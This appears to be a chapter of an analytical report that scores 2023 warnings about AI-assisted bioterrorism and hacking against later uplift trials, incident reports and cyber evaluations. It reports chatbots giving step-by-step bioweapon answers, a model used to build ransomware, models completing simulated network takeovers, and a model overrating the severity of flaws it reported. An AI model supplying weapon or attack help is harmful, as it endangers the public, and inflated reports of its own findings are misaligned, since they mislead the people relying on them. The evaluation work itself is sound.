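The experts' own answers can be read as putting the risk at 1.5% a year now. But those who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s were probably imagining a model that was also much better at everything else a weapon-maker needs. If a model passed early without those other abilities, the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. They had certainly misjudged something, perhaps the test as well as the speed of AI. Many of them later made more reassuring forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab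 Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a mid-2025 laboratory trial.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures by a different method, combining historical cases with expert judgment. It considers only epidemics that one person starts deliberately. If AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly risk of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians.

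### The record of actual incidents

By December 2026, no biological attack was known to have killed large numbers of people with a chatbot's help. This barely helps to show whether the yearly risk of a large man-made epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%, the experts' two figures. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would have to see about 57 years without an epidemic before judging the higher one half as likely as the lower.

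Smaller plots are more common, so they can provide more evidence. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot to poison crowds with ricin, a toxin. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, describes the main suspect as a doctor from Hyderabad who had turned his flat into a makeshift laboratory with two younger accomplices, on the instructions of a handler from Islamic State's Khorasan branch. According to an assessment by the consultancy Indago Technologies, which Alexe cites, the doctor used search engines and at least one public chatbot to look up chemicals and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet managed to isolate any ricin.

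This case shows that a suspected terrorist consulted a chatbot about a toxin, but it provides little evidence on whether the chatbot made him more capable. The man had medical training, he was also using search engines for the same purpose, and he had not succeeded. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so it could not start the kind of epidemic that the 2023 warnings described. So far the Gujarat plot looks like earlier ricin plots and incidents. More than 40 have occurred since the late 1970s, according to an Indian defence institute that Alexe cites, and none caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators made only crude, impure preparations.

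On 25 July 2026, three years to the day after Amodei's testimony, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, and specialists who reviewed the exchanges called some answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). If the report is right, OpenAI's safeguards had gaps during the period for which Amodei had forecast the danger. Those users may still have been unable to make a weapon. Earlier that year, scientists gave the New York Times similar transcripts from several companies' chatbots. Developers replied that such answers did not "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person could do, and experts pointed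 out that making a working weapon still requires controlled materials and repeated practice.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to misuse its models, including for research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Associated Press). Elgan's headline the next day, *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026), went much further, since Anthropic had described research that could have led to such weapons, not the weapons themselves. The first examples Elgan describes are missiles, not biological weapons.

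Violent people have also consulted AI about simpler methods. A chatbot allegedly supplied research on explosives before the 2025 bombing of a California fertility clinic, which killed one person, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) and the incident database that lists it. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a Montreal teenager, arrested in August 2026, who allegedly used AI in planning a school attack. These cases make it less plausible that attackers simply avoid chatbots, and they fit the view that most attackers prefer weapons that are easier to make than a virus.

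An attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss, although people might at first mistake a deliberate epidemic for a natural one. Almost anything short of that could stay hidden. Someone who tries to grow a pathogen and fails has no reason to tell anyone. Police who arrest a plotter may not search his chatbot history, or may keep what they find secret. OpenAI could see the conversations of the users in the Wall Street Journal's report and suspended their accounts, but it did not inform the authorities, which US law did not require. CybersecAsia notes that it is unclear whether users who made similar requests to other companies' chatbots meant harm or were testing the safeguards.

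A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological ones, within seven days. Developers would be unable to report what people do with their own copies of an open-weight model.

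## Chatbots and biological weapons: testing whether novices get help

Large biological attacks are so rare that it could take decades to show whether chatbots make them easier. Researchers can learn something sooner by giving novices a harmless task that takes similar skills and checking whether those with a chatbot do better. The two MIT exercises of 2023 lacked a group that had only the internet, but later trials have included one. Their results seem to conflict. Chatbots helped novices a great deal in answering questions on a computer, but in the largest laboratory trial they made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work.

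### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials are designed like medical trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use chatbots and the internet or to a control group that may use only the internet. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might all pick the chatbot and make it look useful. Random assignment spreads such people roughly evenly when the groups are large, but with five people in each group, one gifted volunteer can still skew the comparison.

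Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a safe substitute task. Choosing the task is difficult because it must be hard enough to leave room for a chatbot to improve on the control group's results, but easy enough that a useful chatbot would produce a measurable number of successes. The people who score the results should be blinded, meaning they don't know who had a chatbot, because a grader who expects chatbots to help may mark the volunteers who used one generously. The volunteers always know which group they are in, because there is no chatbot equivalent of the placebo pill used in drug trials.

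### The first trials, in early 2024

In January 2024 the American research institute RAND and OpenAI each published a trial of this kind. Both tested planning and knowledge, not laboratory work. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. The plans scored slightly worse with one chatbot and slightly better with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that it could easily be due to chance. The chatbots were public versions that often refused to help, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

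OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and supplied a research version that refused less often. Access to the model raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points out of 10 for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. These differences were not statistically significant either, though all four were increases. The two trials gave sceptics reasonable grounds for thinking that the chatbots of 2023 added little to a search engine, but those chatbots were obsolete by the time anyone ran a large laboratory trial.

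### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were novices in the laboratory but not always in the subject.

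The 153 participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to the chatbot group, which could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet, with chatbots blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

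Three of the five tasks were core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Volunteers handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before other staff measured them. The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so.

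The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result, and almost all of them expected a different one. They included 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records.

| Median forecast or result | With chatbots | Internet only | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 21.6 |
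| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard that work is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences in accuracy between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

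### What four successes against five can show

Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759 for the main result. If chatbots made no difference and the nine successes fell on volunteers at random, the chatbot group would get at least four of them about 76% of the time, so the result would be unremarkable. This does not mean there is a 76% probability that chatbots don't help, because a P value cannot provide that probability.

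A confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, better shows what the trial can rule out. The ratio of the two success rates is 5.2% ÷ 6.6%, or 0.79. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the ratio becomes −0.24 and the standard error is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or 0.65. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.51 to 1.04, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62.

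The data are therefore compatible with chatbots either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Most of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on the number of successes, so a trial with 153 volunteers but only nine successes is small for this purpose. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

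Results like these would still be fairly unlikely if chatbots doubled the success rate. If the true rates were 4% without chatbots and 8% with them, the internet group would get five or more successes about one time in five, and the chatbot group would get four or fewer about one time in four. Both would happen together about one time in twenty.

The trial is more informative about absolute than relative uplift. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with chatbots to about 7 points better, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain that the median forecaster predicted. The trial therefore cannot exclude a doubling from a very low base, but it is strong evidence against the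 large jump that most of the experts expected.

The results for individual steps look better for chatbots. Of the volunteers with chatbots, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. The one-sided P value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance between groups that random assignment created.

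The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because they come in sequence and people who get ahead early tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand. Still, the chatbots probably gave some help with individual steps.

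### The computer-based study

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

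Novices with a model answered a little over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the rest, so they gave about three and a half times as many right answers. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chances of being right divided by the chances of being wrong. The effect is still large, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for it.

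On a virology troubleshooting test, the novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models. Specialists working without AI scored 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with models also beat specialists on two of the three other tests that allowed the comparison.

Models working alone often did even better than novices who could consult them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Some novices evidently asked poor questions or overruled good answers, since those who deferred to the models tended to score higher. Novices with models were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. An attacker this overconfident could waste months pursuing wrong answers.

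The study has weaknesses that the headline figure does not reflect. Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of joining a group at random. The other 47 could program and did the longer computing tasks. A few people also found some of the questions online, so the researchers cut one test short.

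Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. Novices without models scored 58% and those with them scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explains the method, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the models' help on the other tests may have come from finding and sorting information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

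### Other laboratory tests and the models of 2026

In a smaller laboratory trial released in December 2025, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, its group would get at least three of those four successes by chance about 26% of the time.

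After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports that three of five succeeded in the control group, but it also describes one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck. The work is best treated as a pilot study, as Romero-Severson and colleagues describe it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reached a more alarming conclusion that month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts who used models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those who used only the internet. The institute also said novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. Five of Active Site's volunteers succeeded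 without one, so this second finding is evidence of uplift only if a control group did worse.

In the main published trials of 2026 models, human volunteers write plans, a format Anthropic had used before. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven AI companies, with a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in these trials contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

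In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus. The graders looked for 18 mistakes, each enough to make the procedure fail. The twelve people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these on average, significantly fewer than the six with only the internet. Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. The trial also shows that results from such small groups are noisy, because people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged more mistakes (6.6) than people in an earlier trial using its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (5.6).

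Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic had five teams of three non-experts use it to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams said it gave them moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is a poor substitute for a comparison with a control group. In Active Site's trial, volunteers with chatbots thought them less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while volunteers without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped.

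No laboratory trial of 2026 models with a control group seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 included a laboratory procedure, but Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that it was simulated and that the model carried it out by itself. The test therefore did not measure whether a novice could do the physical work.

### Why the results differ

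Volunteers in both the Active Site and Scale AI studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between the results. The most obvious difference is that Active Site tested lab work, while Scale AI tested knowledge. A chatbot can name the right technique, but a beginner still has to keep cells alive and free of contamination, a kind of skill biologists call tacit knowledge. Volunteers in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

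*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support this argument. More than half of the people without chatbots grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which requires more computer work beforehand.

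Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chatbot group's conversations and notebooks. They found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right pieces, which implied a success rate of 21% and made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

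Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. If all 60 people who ordered materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues write that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. They work at RAND and at SecureBio, some of whose people issued the 2023 warnings.

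Time may matter too, since Active Site's volunteers had at most 156 hours and a determined attacker could spend a year. Compared with the internet group, the chatbot group did better on the intermediate steps than on the finished work, so more of its members might have finished given a few more months. The internet group might equally have caught up in that time.

Another difference is how well people used the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the chatbots more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. Using a chatbot well may require enough knowledge to notice when an answer is wrong, and novices lack that knowledge.

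Tests of models alone avoid that problem, but their scores are becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard ones. Laboratory trials could fill the gap, but they are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. One of METR's researchers helped to run the trial. Four leading models came out during the trial.

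### Whether to test experts instead

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. A novice may have too much to learn for even a very good chatbot to be enough, whereas a trained biologist may lack only one or two steps. Experts can also recognise bad advice. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists' accuracy improved more than students', which fits this view, but neither gain was statistically significant.

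Other evidence suggests that models help less specialised people more. In June, Anthropic asked six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. In September, with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Every team had the model, so neither exercise can show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. The April test, in which biologists had to write a virus procedure, included a control group, and the model helped, though not enough.

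Experts are more likely to succeed than novices, but there are far more novices. If there were 10,000 specialists and 10 million people with a little scientific education, a chatbot that raised the share of specialists who could make a dangerous virus from 50% to 60% would add 1,000 capable people. Raising the share of the larger group by 0.01 percentage points would add just as many. Active Site's trial would probably have missed even an increase of 5 percentage points, which is 500 times as large. Finding no effect among novices is therefore good evidence that most of them cannot do the work, but poor evidence that the number who can has stayed the same.

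The critics are right that trials on novices alone cannot measure the whole danger. Researchers also need to test experts, preferably in a laboratory, and there seems to be no published trial of that kind. METR expects such trials to be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer supervision. Novices are still the right group for scoring the warnings of 2023, because those warnings were mainly about people without training.

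### What the trials imply for the 2023 warnings

The trials support the more cautious claims made in 2023. Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts to reliably cause a pandemic, and nothing in the 2024 trials suggests otherwise. Amodei said that models supplied some missing steps, but unreliably. That also fits the later evidence well, since Active Site's volunteers got useful instructions for growing cells and wrong answers about DNA.

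The evidence gives less support to his forecast of a substantial risk that AI would fill in "all the missing pieces" between July 2025 and July 2026. Active Site's trial ran from June to August 2025, as that period began. Its volunteers had a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to acquire, and those with chatbots used models without safety filters. Even so, about 95% of the chatbot group did not complete the core tasks. In Anthropic's own trials of April and June 2026, near the end of the period, the written plans still had serious gaps. These results are fairly strong evidence that AI could not fill in all the missing pieces for typical novices by the summer of 2025, and weaker evidence that it still could not a year later. They do not show that he was wrong to call the risk substantial, because a substantial risk may not come true.

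The results changed expert opinion less than the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

Forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the chatbot group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% of people succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.7%, up from 0.3%. A fivefold difference in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk, because an attacker would still have to want to cause an outbreak, get the materials and avoid being caught. A trial the size of Active Site's could easily detect that difference, since about 19 people in the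 chatbot group would succeed, compared with about four in the other.

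## AI-assisted hacking: the warnings and the damage so far

There is far more evidence for checking warnings about AI-assisted hacking than for those about AI-assisted biological attacks. Large biological attacks are too rare to produce useful statistics, but criminals attack computers every day, and several organisations keep running totals of software flaws, fixes and break-ins. It is still hard to tell how much AI has added to the damage, because hackers were already doing plenty before chatbots existed.

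### Beginners' malware and the dated forecasts

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were using it to write malware. One of them said the script he had posted was the first he had ever written. In March, Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that ChatGPT was an invaluable source of malicious code for would-be criminals with little technical knowledge.

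Neither warning included a date or an estimate of the damage. Both were right about what AI could do when they appeared, since beginners could already get simple malicious code from a chatbot. A well-documented case of harm took longer to emerge. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used its Claude model to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and was selling it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the essential parts alone. This is the kind of help Europol warned about, though the evidence is one company's interpretation of one user's conversations.

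Much of what chatbots write for attackers doesn't work. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to take control of the software. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reported that fake AI-written exploits had become common whenever a flaw made the news. Peterson works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. When his team rejected code posted as an exploit, the usual reason was that it contained no exploit.

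Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, made forecasts that are easier to score because they have deadlines and use probability terms with fixed meanings. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%.

| NCSC forecast | Made in | Covers the period to | Result by November 2026 |
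|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | January 2024 | Early 2026 | Damage rose, but AI's share of the rise is unknown |
| More advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | January 2024 | End of 2024 | Apparently right |
| AI will almost certainly shorten the time between the publication of a flaw and attacks on it | May 2025 | 2027 | On course |
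| AI's most important contribution is highly likely to be finding and exploiting flaws | May 2025 | 2027 | On course |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | May 2025 | 2027 | Open, though models have completed them in simulations |

The first forecast is the hardest to judge because it is about what AI would add. Losses reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. But they had also risen by more than a fifth in 2023, when chatbots were still new to most criminals. The second forecast fits tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that in the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners.

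### The evidence behind the Mythos warning

Eleven months after the NCSC's second set of forecasts, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set out the company's evidence the same day. Its best-known result comes from a test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws in one version of Firefox, and the browser's developers fixed them in the next. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

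This shows a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but not in the ability to find them, because Opus 4.6 had already found these flaws. The exploits were also less dangerous than they sound. A security researcher cited by Newport noted that the test was run with some of the browser's usual protections switched off. Anthropic had given the same caveat about Opus 4.6's exploits. In a separate case, Mythos Preview did write a browser exploit that got past such protections.

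Carlini and colleagues also wrote that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. One flaw it found, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The search that found it took a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. That is closer to the fears of 2023 than anything else in the announcement, although engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

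Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic kept the details secret and published digital fingerprints of some of them. Once those details are public, anyone can check them against the fingerprints to confirm that Anthropic had them in April. Anthropic also hired security professionals to check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of cases.

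The most useful early evidence from outside the company came from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

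Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version of the model in May and that it finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. That improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their nine combined successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace.

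This is much stronger than OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2, which consisted mainly of sample texts and, later, surveys of how credible readers found them. Anyone with the same software can test whether an exploit works, while a text that readers find credible may not deceive anyone who matters. However, both companies' evidence was mostly about what their models could do. Neither could show in advance how many criminals would use such a model, or how much damage they would do.

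### Glasswing and the models that followed

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Its programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with partners including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

Anthropic reported that by May one software release from its partner Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders can do little to check how much of this was due to Mythos. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws partners find and quietly fix in their own products do not appear in Anthropic's public records.

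In June Anthropic put a Mythos model on general sale with safeguards. The US government's order soon forced the company to withdraw that model and one other for some weeks. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Those who qualify can use its most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with less filtering than ordinary customers get.

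### Was the warning publicity?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought the June release showed that the warning about Mythos had been hype. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described seven years of such warnings as "Scare, hype, release." He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos warning, and that two months later, after adding "some guardrails", the company was selling a model that was supposed to be too dangerous.

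The release is weak evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic had written in April that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Marcus could fairly reply that two months was a short time to develop and test those safeguards.

Newport judged Mythos an incremental improvement partly because, by Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 serious flaws, and Mythos Preview had raised the score on a standard security test only from 66.6% to 83.1%. But those scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, and in the Firefox experiment it succeeded about ninety times as often. Mythos Preview may have improved moderately at reproducing known flaws, which the standard test measures, and far more at turning them into exploits.

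Newport also cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all recognised a flaw that Anthropic had presented as an impressive find. A reader replied under his essay that the experimenters had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, and quoted the experimenters' caveat that the results were an upper bound on what such models would achieve unaided. The experiment did not test whether the models would know where to look in a large program, which is much of the difficulty.

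The security expert Bruce Schneier made a narrower criticism in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He welcomed the discovery of the flaws but objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

The strongest replies came from maintainers, who look after open-source programs and have to read the bug reports. According to The Decoder, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written reports had been obviously poor and rather funny until "the world switched". He was talking about AI reports in general, so his account supports the claim that AI had become good at finding flaws, but Schneier could accept it and still deny that Mythos was special.

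Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, has provided evidence for both sides. In the spring he was spending hours a day on AI-written reports. Yet when Mythos examined curl, it produced five supposedly confirmed flaws, and he accepted only one, which was of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. He and his tools had worked through 34 of them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of those, nineteen were not security flaws, and six were real but minor.

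Outside scrutiny has weakened the warning's claim about severity, as we would expect if the warning was mostly publicity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. If the same ratio applied to all of Anthropic's findings, about 560 of every 1,000 flaws that Claude rated high or critical would keep that rating. Claude's ratings would then be seriously exaggerated, but many dangerous flaws would remain.

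Researchers could test Schneier's view of Mythos more directly by giving Mythos, its predecessor and rival models the same programs and the same budget, without hints, and having maintainers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. If Mythos did no better than the others, Schneier would be right about the model, though the warning about AI in general could still be sound. The test could not reveal Anthropic's motives, since a company can issue a true warning partly because it is good for business.

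### Twice as many flaws, and how many attackers used

Most publicly known software flaws get an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Another tracker's 2026 count was about 2,500 lower. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the full year. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help.

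VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with only 442 of these discoveries, about 0.5% of the year's total. The surge therefore supports the general claim that AI had become good at finding flaws, and does not depend on one unusual model. It is also partly good news, because most of these flaws would have existed even if no one had found them, and developers can only fix the ones they know about.

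Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck had recorded 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November, about 1.4% of the number of new entries. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the same percentage for the first half of the year. If that percentage holds while the number of new entries doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

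In fact the share was higher in 2025. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 newly exploited flaws that year, which is 1.8% of 48,150. At that rate, attackers would have used about 1,840 flaws by mid-November 2026. The recorded number rose by about half instead of doubling:

| Who counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 432 in the first half of 2025 | 495 in the first half of 2026 | Up 15% |
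| VulnCheck | 884 in all of 2025 | 1,363 by 13 November 2026 | Up 54%, with seven weeks left |
| Google | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in January to August 2026 | Up 11%, or 67% per month |

The VulnCheck figures imply that attackers began using about 83 flaws a month in the first half of 2026 and about 190 a month after that. Either exploitation accelerated sharply, or the November figure includes cases that the half-year report would have left out. A real acceleration is plausible because the number of new entries also grew much faster after June. Google's total is far smaller because it counts only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

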